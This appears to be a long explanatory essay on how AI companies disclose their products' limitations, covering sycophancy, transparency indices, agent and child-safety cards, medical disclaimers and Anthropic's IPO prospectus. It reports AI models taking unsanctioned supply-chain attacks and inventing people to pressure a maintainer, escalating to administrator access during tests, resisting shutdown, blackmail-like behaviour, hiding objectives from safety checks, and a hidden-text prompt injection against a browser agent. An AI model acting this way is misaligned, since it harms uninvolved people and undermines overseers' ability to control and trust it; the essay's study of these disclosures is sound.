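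By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised better training and more safeguards, and noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Willison (2025), who writes a blog about AI, called that post "relatively thin". He was delighted with OpenAI's longer follow-up, and compared it to a good report on a technical outage. The follow-up is more useful because it identifies the test OpenAI lacked, so other developers can check whether they have it.

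This failure was foreseeable. OpenAI knew about the risk, had a vague warning from its testers, and knew or could have found out that it had no test for it. It could have written on 24 April: "Some testers found this version's manner slightly off. We do not yet test whether it agrees with users too readily." Instead, OpenAI did not actively announce the change, which it expected to be subtle. It later admitted that its release notes had too little information.

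OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely. It planned to let some volunteers try new versions early. It also promised to explain known limitations when it announces smaller updates, as it already did for major launches.

The company kept at least part of this promise. Its GPT-5 system card of August 2025 includes results from a sycophancy test, with GPT-4o for comparison. In October 2025, 14 months after the GPT-4o system card named emotional reliance as a risk, OpenAI said its standard safety tests for new models would include it. By then the company faced lawsuits over harm that families blamed on ChatGPT. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, along with GPT-4.1.

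### Mythos 5: a broad warning and an unexpected failure

UK AISI found a different sort of surprise in July 2026 while testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the challenge across seven models. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting real-world harm.

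The conditions were unusual because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the challenge appear impossible to solve by permitted means. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge.

Anthropic had warned of such conduct seven weeks earlier. In the June card, it wrote that Mythos 5 sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions" to achieve a user's goals, and that the model showed internal signs of recognising these actions as wrong. In one example, Claude tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. The company therefore knew about this general kind of behaviour, but it would have been hard for a reader of that warning to predict a campaign of deception against a stranger. AISI itself said that it had not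 anticipated conduct so extensive or severe.

*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, 13 independent runs would give a 95% chance of seeing such actions at least once. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. Still, a shortage of tests is a poor explanation for the surprise. More likely, nobody had tried this model on a task this hard with so much freedom.

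Järviniemi and colleagues then recreated the situation in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When asked about an attack, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that it would harm a real person and was not allowed. When the model was left to continue the task, it attacked every time, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. A developer therefore can't find out how a model will behave by asking it, and a disclosure based on the model's answers would have been far too reassuring.

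AISI soon developed a standard test for this unexpected behaviour. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (28 September 2026) reports that AISI tested OpenAI's new model before release and saw the behaviour more often than in two earlier OpenAI models. By then, a developer could publish a rate for a failure that nobody could have listed in July.

### Are warnings about unknown risks worth printing?

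One objection is that a company tells readers nothing by warning them about risks it doesn't understand. A warning like "The product may behave in unexpected ways" doesn't help a customer choose between two chatbots or use either one differently. It mainly helps the company, which can cite it after almost any accident.

A company can report a risk it does not yet understand by naming a particular gap in its testing, which is more useful than a general warning about unknown risks. If a company writes that it has not tested conversations of more than 50 messages, a customer can keep conversations short, test some longer ones, or ask a competitor for its results. The statement can also be false, so the company takes a risk by making it.

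A company that said it had not tested for a risk would also avoid the unfair suspicion in Dye's model, as long as buyers had a reason to believe it, such as a penalty for lying or a check by evaluators who work inside the company.

The Mythos 5 warning falls between the two kinds. It was more than a formality, because it described behaviour that Anthropic had seen. But AISI, which had tested the model before release, did not tell its agents to avoid deceiving people, because that had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. If the warning had specified which tools and tasks Anthropic's tests covered, AISI might have restricted internet access. The extra detail might also have changed nothing, since AISI was already used to running tests without that restriction.

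A company can't list everything it hasn't tested, because the list would be endless, but it can start with the gaps that affect the most common uses of its product. People often ask Copilot medical questions on their phones, so any gap in the testing of medical answers would go near the top of its list. A company may also have to withhold a gap if disclosing it would mainly help attackers. For example, if nobody has tested the safeguards in a particular language, the company may need to test them before reporting the gap.

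A company can also name a gap and then leave it open. OpenAI wrote about emotional reliance in August 2024, but its release process still had no test for it in April 2025. A target date for the test would make such delays easier to see. In June 2026, less than five months before the US midterm elections, Anthropic called its longer election test a priority for future releases but did not say when the test would be ready.

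## Do more capable products come with fuller reports?

Researchers' counts of what companies publish about models, agents and image generators only partly support the idea that the most capable products come with the fullest accounts of their faults. OpenAI did follow this pattern when it published long cards for its strongest models and none for GPT-4.1, which it did not consider a frontier model.

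### Thirteen companies, 100 questions

The broadest count, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers of foundation models from 0 to 100. Foundation models are the large general models on which companies build chatbots and other products. Each of the 100 indicators is a question about what the company has made public, and a sufficient answer earns one point. Thirty-four are about what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power; 30 are about the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release; and 36 are about how people use it and what the company does afterwards.

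The index measures openness, not safety, so a company earns the point whether the result it publishes is good or bad. On some questions, a company can also earn the point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the firm that has it.

Seven companies filled in their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored each of the 1,300 answers and agreed on 89.4% of them. Companies could then dispute their scores or publish more information, and the average score rose by almost ten points.

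The table shows each company's total and its points on the ten indicators most closely related to limitations. "Business" means the company sold programmers access to its model but had no consumer app, and "consumer" means the reverse.

| Company | Model | Customers | Total (of 100) | Risks (of 5) | Mitigations (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Business | 95 | 5 | 4 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Business | 72 | 2 | 2 |
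| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Business | 66 | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Both | 46 | 3 | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Both | 41 | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Business | 39 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Both | 35 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Both | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Consumer | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Both | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Both | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Midjourney | V7 | Consumer | 14 | 0 | 0 |
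| xAI | Grok 3 | Both | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Capability is a poor guide to how a company ranks. Wan and colleagues chose both Anthropic and xAI because they are at the technical frontier, yet Anthropic scored 46 and xAI 14, against an average of just under 41. IBM, which has the highest score in the index's history, put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, a modest sum for a flagship model.

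The largest American developers mostly rank in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Microsoft declined to take part, so it has no score to compare with its Copilot note.

The four business-focused developers average 68 points, the seven that serve both businesses and consumers average 30, and the two consumer-focused ones average 22.5. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model takes on that model's risks, so it has good reason to ask questions before it buys. But Amazon, one of the four business-focused developers, scored only 39, so the gap depends on the other three. The gap is also widest for disclosures about training data and computing power, from which a user learns little about where a chatbot fails. On the ten risk and mitigation indicators, business-focused developers average 6 points,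 the mixed group 2.9 and the consumer-focused pair 0.5.

### What they report about risks

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits.

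Companies were more willing to name risks than to measure them. Nine listed the risks they had considered, five named the outside risk evaluators they had hired, and only IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests.

Eight companies listed the safeguards they had added in post-training and five matched them to particular risks, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well the safeguards worked. No company published enough detail for outsiders to repeat its safeguard tests.

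Two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, do better on the ten risk and mitigation indicators than their totals suggest. They share second place with seven points each, although OpenAI is seventh overall. Google has three points and xAI has none, so frontier developers as a group are not consistently open about risks either.

The index is less informative about everyday failures. Earlier editions had separate questions about limitations, but in 2025 the researchers merged them into the questions about risks. A developer could earn the point for listing its risks by covering weapons and cyberattacks, even if it leaves out common errors such as false dates.

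The company reports help readers tell withheld information from missing information, which is a problem for readers of the Copilot note. For 27 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary. Amazon acknowledged for 33 indicators that it did not disclose the information publicly, and Google acknowledged the same for 30, sometimes with a reason specific to the question.

### Did companies become less open?

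The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The 2024 and 2025 scores are hard to compare because the researchers changed both the indicators and the companies. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, nine stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Some also became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the ones it had specifically trained for.

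The four companies new to the index, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell from about 55 to 49, so most of the 17-point drop comes from the change in which companies were scored. That six-point fall may also partly reflect the harder questions.

Scores also depend on whether companies participate. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary, reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for those whose reports the researchers prepared. The difference is partly due to secrecy and partly due to the researchers missing information that only an employee could easily find.

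Some companies clearly disclosed less. In 2024, Meta listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it had considered for Llama 2, including unqualified medical, financial and legal advice. It published no such list for Llama 4, and no technical report. Its total score fell from 60 to 31. OpenAI described in its GPT-4 card how it detected and punished misuse, but said much less about this in its o3 card. But over the same year, IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 and Writer's from 56 to 72.

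The December 2025 edition is the newest, and the models it covers are now several generations old. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the finding that transparency declined in 2025, and adds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes how Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 documents to see whether 13 providers share information on usage, incidents and policy violations after release.

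### Agents that do more and disclose less

A product also becomes more capable when it can act for its user. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents available at the end of 2025 in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They relied on public information and emails from developers, and did not test the agents. Eight of their 45 questions about each agent concerned safety, and they found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety answers (56%).

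| Type of agent | Number | Safety answers with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Browser agents click, type and buy things on web pages, and users often have little chance to intervene once an agent starts. Perplexity's Comet had one of the highest levels of autonomy in the index, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to it, no outside testing and no benchmark results. Security researchers had shown in 2025 that hidden text on a web page could make Comet carry out an attacker's commands. So the public learned about a serious limitation from outsiders, although Perplexity had published research on reducing such attacks.

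Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Many of the others run on a model that has a card, but that card doesn't cover the tools, memory and permissions that another company has added. Only Claude Code had public information on all eight safety questions. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had public information on one.

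Business products did worst in this count, although business-focused developers did best in the Transparency Index. One reason is that the two projects examined different things. IBM can publish a lot about how it trained Granite without anyone having tested an office agent built on it. Companies that sell workflow agents also tend to treat safety as a matter of certificates and data security. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm test whether attackers could break into its Breeze agents, but did not publish the method or results. It also leaves customers to set many of the safeguards, so it can't fully describe the agent they will end up with.

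These are counts of public documents, and a company may have run tests that it never published. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Some gaps may therefore exist because the researchers missed information and nobody corrected the entry.

### Child safety: a gap and an exception

Offenders use image generators to make sexual images of children, a danger that developers would be expected to mention. In *Position*, a paper for a July 2026 conference, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues checked the public documents of 14 popular image and video generators. They recorded whether each product had a model or system card and whether the card reported any evaluation concerning children, explicit content or child sexual abuse material.

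A prominent place on a leaderboard did not guarantee a card. Kale and colleagues picked 14 products from public leaderboards, and nine of them had a card. Runway Gen 4.5, Grok Imagine, Midjourney, Pika and Luma did not. Only the cards for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 covered children and abuse material. OpenAI's card for DALL-E 3, an older image generator, covered explicit content in general. The other six cards, including those for Google's Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1, covered none of these three subjects.

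Kale and colleagues emphasise that a missing entry doesn't mean the product has no safeguards. US law also prohibits developers from deliberately generating this material, even to test a model, so they can either test related but legal requests or not test at all. A detailed description of weak safeguards could also lead offenders to the product that is easiest to misuse. These are good reasons to leave out some results, but a developer could still state which kinds of test it ran and which it could not run.

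OpenAI went much further in November 2026, when it published a card for a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Platforms and investigators can use such a tool to find previously unidentified images. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation that supplied access-controlled data from past cases.

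The card gives results by estimated age, race and sex. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. It therefore missed images of Black children at least about two and a half times as often. The rates in real use will differ if the test images were not typical.

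These breakdowns by group are close to what Margaret Mitchell and colleagues had in mind when they proposed model cards. Mitchell and the other writers who praised the classifier card could not say whether competing classifiers do better, because the makers of those tools publish no cards. OpenAI's candour therefore makes its classifier look worse than products whose faults are undisclosed, as the economists' models predict.

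The classifier's limitations were probably easier to disclose than ChatGPT's because it is a much narrower product. It has one task, and testers can compare each answer with the verified status of the image. Its users are organisations that need the error rates to decide when a person should review the result. A chatbot answers too many kinds of question for one table to describe it as well, but its developer could still publish a similar table for medical questions or voting dates.

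### Why page counts mislead

The cards for the leading chatbots have become very long. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards totaling roughly 476,000 words, which would take 33 hours to read at 240 words a minute. The system cards in the collection average about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's are the longest on average. OpenAI's longest card, for GPT-6 Astra, is shorter than the 30,700-word average, at about 28,000 words according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*.

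That doesn't make Anthropic more open about any particular fault. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards consist largely of capability benchmarks, while others give more space to safety tests, behaviour or the decision to release the model. The number of measurements reported ranges from a handful to dozens. Even when two companies use the same benchmark, their scores are hard to compare because they may let their models reason for different lengths of time or run different parts of the test.

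Likewise, Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers severe risks at length, while Microsoft's Copilot note briefly covers everyday faults. A customer who wants to know how often a chatbot misreads a web page could learn more from a single error rate than from either document.

Length also depends on how a company divides up its material. OpenAI kept its GPT-5.2 update short by referring to two earlier cards, which contain much of what a reader needs. Anthropic's June card covers two models, which makes it longer without necessarily adding detail about either. A company can also fill many pages with tests that its model passes. By contrast, IBM used seven lines to answer the Transparency Index's question about risk results, and earned the same point as a long chapter would have. It listed seven scores, from 0.81 for leaks of personal information to 0.87 for deception, where a higher score is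 better.

A better measure of disclosure than a card's length would count the failures for which the card gives a rate, the number of trials and the version tested, as well as the gaps that the developer admits. Nobody appears to have done this for the leading cards of 2026. It would take judgement, because one failure can appear in several tests.

### The vanishing medical disclaimer

While the cards grew, chatbots largely stopped adding warnings to medical answers. *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested successive generations of models on 500 medical questions. It also tested models that accept images on 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions. The study searched the replies for disclaimers, which had to acknowledge that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice.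 A suggestion to see a doctor was not enough.

The share of answers to the written questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For the images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

The fall is probably too large to be an accident of wording, although the set of models changed from year to year, as it did in the Transparency Index. The study covers only the text of the replies, so it would not detect a fixed warning under the chat window, which a company may have kept after removing warnings from the answers. The study also ended before the 2026 models came out.

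### Do better models need fewer warnings?

One defence of the decline in disclaimers is that the answers have improved. Sharma and colleagues found that models which interpreted the medical images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers. If a model is nearly always right, a warning on every reply wastes the reader's time and may frighten them away from good advice.

The benefit of a better model depends partly on what its users do. Suppose a chatbot gets ten of every 100 health answers wrong, and its users check half of the answers and catch every error in those they check. Five errors get through. If a new version gets five answers wrong but its users stop checking, five errors still get through, and users are no safer. Experiments with users can show whether a disclaimer would keep them checking.

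Better models justify fewer general warnings, as long as the remaining ones appear where they are needed. A developer could use a model's signals of uncertainty to show warnings mainly on doubtful answers, or show them where a mistake would be dangerous. Sharma and colleagues instead found that disclaimers were rarer in answers about emergencies and drug interactions than in answers about mental health, although a wrong answer about a drug interaction can kill someone.

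An improved model also gives its developer more to disclose. If a developer knows that its model's error rate has fallen from 10% to 2%, it could publish both figures and list the questions the model still gets wrong. That would be more useful than the old disclaimer and would also advertise the improvement.

### Does capability cause disclosure?

More capable products do not reliably come with fuller reports. The link is strongest at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leading models come with long reports and tests of severe risks. It does not hold for xAI's Grok 3, the leading image generators that lack model or system cards, or the most autonomous agents. Even at OpenAI, one of the frankest disclosures is about a narrow classifier.

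Where more capable products do have fuller reports, these counts can't show that capability is the cause. A model that might help someone build a weapon needs tests that a weaker model doesn't, so capability could lengthen a card directly. But the companies with the strongest models also have more staff, get more attention from journalists and have made more promises to governments, any of which could lead to a longer card.

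It is hard to tell why xAI published its first full card when it did. Campsie and colleagues write that Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation. It was presumably more capable than Grok 3, which fits the idea that capability brings disclosure. But penalties under the European Union's AI Act were also due to begin that month for developers of general models, according to Wan and colleagues. Or xAI may have wanted to catch up with competitors, which had been publishing long cards for years.

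Comparing models from the same company would remove some of these differences. OpenAI chose to publish a card for o3 but not for the weaker GPT-4.1, which is better evidence that capability affects disclosure than any ranking of companies. But this is only one decision, and OpenAI has since included weaker models in its cards.

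## Do users, customers and investors get the same account?

Most of the documents described so far are for people who use, build on or study a product. The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 for its first public sale of shares describes many of the same weaknesses to investors. Anyone can compare it with the company's help pages to see which facts each audience is given.

### Material to whom?

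Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose material information. Information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably influence the decisions of a report's main readers. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) applies this test to AI companies and points out that what counts as material depends on what the reader has to decide. Investors decide where to put their money, and governments decide what to regulate. A model's benchmark scores may help a customer choose a product but are unlikely to matter much to an investor.

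Suppose an AI office assistant misreads one in 20 scanned invoices. An accounting firm would probably not buy it, but a novelist wouldn't care. An investor would first ask how much the developer earns from accountants. If they bring in 2% of its revenue and half of them leave, the developer loses 1% of its revenue, which is too little for most investors to care about the error rate.

The non-profit Partnership on AI's July 2026 draft, *AI Disclosure Recommendations*, distinguishes financial materiality, which concerns investors and lenders, from impact materiality, which concerns readers interested in effects on people, society or the environment. A company can rank those effects by how many people they reach, how severe the harm is and whether it can be undone. Partnership on AI also tells companies to leave out immaterial information, even if a reporting standard calls for it, because important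 facts can get lost in long disclosures. But it also asks them to pay special attention to unknown risks and risks with incomplete information, which are hard to describe briefly.

Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope advises it, so their article explains the draft but isn't independent support for it. The recommendations are voluntary and rely on existing definitions of materiality. Those definitions suit a prospectus, whose main reader is the investor, better than a chatbot's help page, which serves parents, students and lawyers. Securities rules don't require the help page to include everything that might change those readers' decisions.

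US regulators have not added special rules for AI, so each company applies the general test itself. In late 2025 an advisory committee of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, proposed that companies report how their boards oversee AI and, where material, how it affects their operations and consumers. According to The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025), the SEC's chair and another commissioner signalled that they saw no need for specific guidance.

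### Anthropic's prospectus

The prospectus is part of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before it first sells shares to the US public. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. SpaceX's risk factors fill 38 of more than 250 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's section at about 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta.

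Many of these risks, such as a shortage of computing power or the loss of key staff, are not limitations of the product, but others concern what the models do on their own. Anthropic warns that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also reports that AI models, including its own, have already shown behaviour resembling blackmail and tried to resist shutdown. The filing also covers the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, which Anthropic had already disclosed. In one, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

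Other warnings concern the company's ability to notice such behaviour. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives. Anthropic says its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". The models also do a growing share of the company's coding and research, including safety research, so a misbehaving model could damage the training of later ones. Mills adds that the models may work too fast for human reviewers to keep up.

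The filing also covers misuse. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It states that its most capable models have demonstrated abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Investors can see from "have been" that people have already beaten the safeguards, whereas Microsoft's Copilot note mostly describes failures that "might" occur.

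### Why the section is so long

US rules encourage this sort of detail. Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, which the National Law Review reprints, calls for companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment "speculative or risky". The company must put each risk under its own heading and, according to the text on FindLaw, explain concisely how the risk affects the company or its shares. If the discussion exceeds 15 pages, the company must add a summary of up to two pages. Anthropic's discussion is about six times the 15-page threshold.

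The SEC hoped for shorter risk-factor sections when it revised its rule in *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020), partly to discourage repetition and immaterial disclosure. But a company's lawyers have a strong reason to keep adding warnings. Brittney Ball, who writes a newsletter on technical documentation, describes risk factors as text that has to hold up if a shareholder sues (Ball, 2026, *This Week In AI Docs*). Shareholders who lose money may well complain about a known risk that the company left out, but hardly anyone sues over an unnecessary warning. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common in IPO filings.

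Anthropic also warns investors that its openness is a risk, because its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). In the economists' models, companies keep quiet when disclosure is costly. Anthropic confirms in this warning that it sees such a cost, but it doesn't say how large the cost is, and it has gone on publishing research about its models' faults.

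The legal consequences of disclosing a limitation may also differ between documents. Disclosing it in the risk factors helps the company answer a shareholder who says it hid the problem. Disclosing it on a help page warns users, but an injured user's lawyer could quote the page to show that the company knew. A company could therefore be franker with investors than with users, even if nobody there intends to mislead anyone.

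### Six facts on their way to the user

Ball tested whether Anthropic's users get the same facts as its investors. She read the prospectus as amended on 17 November, the day before Anthropic expected to set its share price. She picked six risk-factor disclosures that would change a decision by a user, a parent or a business customer, and left out matters such as insurance and the supply of computing power. She then looked for each fact in Anthropic's help centre, its privacy pages for business customers and its research posts.

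A disclosure earned two points if a page for users gave the same specific fact. It earned one point if users got a weaker version or the fact appeared publicly only in a research post, and none if Ball found it only in the prospectus. One disclosure, on hallucination, earned two points, four earned one and one earned none, for a total of 6 out of 12.

The total depends heavily on Ball's choices. With only six items, replacing the one that scored zero with one that scored two would raise the result from 50% to 67%. Giving full marks to the two disclosures that appeared in research posts would also raise it to 67%. Ball gave a research post one point even if it was more detailed than the prospectus, because a user who never finds it learns nothing from it. That is reasonable for a parent, but a programmer who builds on Claude might well read the research. Ball also scored the items alone, whereas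 two people independently scored every answer in the Transparency Index. She publishes her scoring rule and links to the documents, so others can repeat the test with different items.

The test also measures whether two accounts match, not whether either is good, so a company could score 12 out of 12 by being equally vague with everyone. Because Ball started from the prospectus, she could not find limitations disclosed to users but not to investors. For example, one of Anthropic's help articles, *Claude is producing links that don't work*, warns that Claude may falsely claim to have sent an email, which users need to know more than shareholders do.

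Hallucination and age checks are two of Ball's six subjects, and Anthropic's pages largely support her account of both. In *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses*, Anthropic defines hallucination and gives the example of quotations that sound authoritative but have no basis in fact. It tells users to check high-stakes advice carefully and to open the sources that Claude cites. The page is more helpful than the reliability entry in Microsoft's Copilot note, which has no example. But Anthropic says only that false answers occur "occasionally" and gives no rate, so full marks in Ball's test do not mean that Anthropic tells users how often Claude is wrong.

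Anthropic's page for parents, *Age assurance on Claude*, leaves out more. The company says its consumer product is only for adults and that people must confirm they are 18 or over when they set up an account. It has systems to detect younger users and disables accounts that show signs of one. The owner can get the account back by passing a check with Yoti, an outside company that estimates age from a selfie or examines an identity document. Anthropic explains what happens to the selfie but not how often the system misses a child or locks out an adult. The page also doesn't mention that minors have got through, which Anthropic tells investors, according to Ball.

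A careful parent could guess that some underage users get in, since a system for finding them would otherwise be pointless. But "confirm" can sound as if someone checks users' ages. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a guide for families from March, said more plainly that the age limit required users to report their own age. A parent who believes the system works may see no need to block Claude on a child's laptop, so the omission is material to that parent under the definition used for investors. Anthropic might not want to explain how teenagers evade the checks, but it could write "Some people under 18 have used Claude despite these checks" without doing so.

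The table compares three of the subjects. The prospectus column relies on Ball for the first two and on Mills for the third.

| Subject | Investors | Users and parents | Developers and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Hallucination is a risk | An explanation, an example and advice to check | Ways to reduce it, such as allowing Claude to answer "I don't know" |
| Minors | Some have got past the age checks | How the checks work, but not that they have failed | A reminder that each developer must deal with the risks in its own product |
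| Break-ins during tests | Unauthorised access to real systems, with details of one incident | Nothing in the articles on false answers and age checks | A detailed research post |

The first row, taken from Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, shows developers getting more practical help than ordinary users. In *Child safety guidance for developers*, the source for the second row, Anthropic says its consumer services are for adults but developers control their own products and users. A parent may therefore also need to ask which other apps run on Claude.

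The age checks and the break-ins are different problems. Anthropic had described the break-ins publicly before it filed the prospectus, so a link from a help page would be enough to inform users. The two help articles date from March and May, well before the research post of 9 September, and Ball found nothing in them that could lead readers to it. Investors, by contrast, got three amendments to the prospectus in about three weeks. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the early November amendment added text on AI safety.

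Business customers share some interests with investors. Ball examined Anthropic's pages on zero data retention, an arrangement under which a provider does not store a customer's conversations. A law firm might need this before it can put clients' documents into Claude. This also matters to shareholders, because customers who cannot get the arrangement may buy from someone else. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, mentions data retention problems with Claude Fable among the likely reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). When a limitation costs the company sales, investors and customers both have a reason to press for a clear account of it, but a child's use of Claude is less likely to affect revenue.

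### Candour, caution or harm to the wrong people?

Commentators disagree about how candid the 93 pages are. Mills calls the filing "an unusually candid warning" and says no other company in modern history has gone to such existential extremes in its risk factors. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic downplays the danger considerably to sound like a normal company. He complains that it mentions the risk to human survival only briefly and in the passive voice.

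He has a point about the grammar. The key sentence, quoted by ABC News, begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", which attributes the worry to unnamed people without stating what the company itself believes. The two judgements are compatible, though. A brief mention of human extinction is extreme for a prospectus but mild for a company whose chief executive, according to Nolan, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

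Warnings written for legal protection can still be true and candid. A better test of candour than motive is whether the filing revealed anything new. In Ball's comparison, five of the six facts had appeared elsewhere in public, at least in a weaker form. On that small sample, the prospectus mostly collects admissions Anthropic had already made, which is still useful to anyone who doesn't follow its research posts.

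Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that Anthropic's prospectus mentions job losses, rogue agents and concentrated power only as possible harms to the company. He compares the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam. The register's examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying too much on AI, and a Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing text.

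Claude didn't harm any of these three people, so they are weaker examples of what Anthropic left out. His point about overreliance, or accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, is stronger. He found that the prospectus mentions overreliance once in passing and never mentions the loss of skills. An office worker who uses Claude every day could easily experience both, with no immediate cost to shareholders.

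Item 105 largely explains this. It requires a company to describe how each risk affects the company or its shares, so Anthropic would have had to write about human extinction as a business problem even if it cared only about the public. Chakravorti accepts that a prospectus has a particular purpose, and proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", for everyone other than investors. It would have to state who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He argues that investors would benefit too, because harm to outsiders can later hurt them through lawsuits or lost customers.

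Anthropic has some legal basis for writing such a statement. As a public benefit corporation, it is required by Delaware law to balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct materially affects, as well as its stated public purpose. Chakravorti notes that the law also requires periodic statements about how it has served those people, and complains that Anthropic's statements describe effort rather than results. A new statement would help researchers and campaigners, but most parents would be no more likely to read it than the prospectus. Adding one sentence to the page about age checks would help parents more.

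### When the advertisement leaves out the limit

People usually see a product's advertising before its documentation. In June 2025 the National Advertising Division (NAD), part of an industry body that reviews US advertising, published a decision on Microsoft's website claims for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Unlike a regulator, the NAD cannot issue fines. *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (BBB National Programs, 2025) summarises the case, which began as routine monitoring.

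| Microsoft's claim | What the NAD found | What it recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot can summarise, rewrite and draft from a user's files | Microsoft had reasonable support, and the limits it left out did not affect how people use Copilot | No change |
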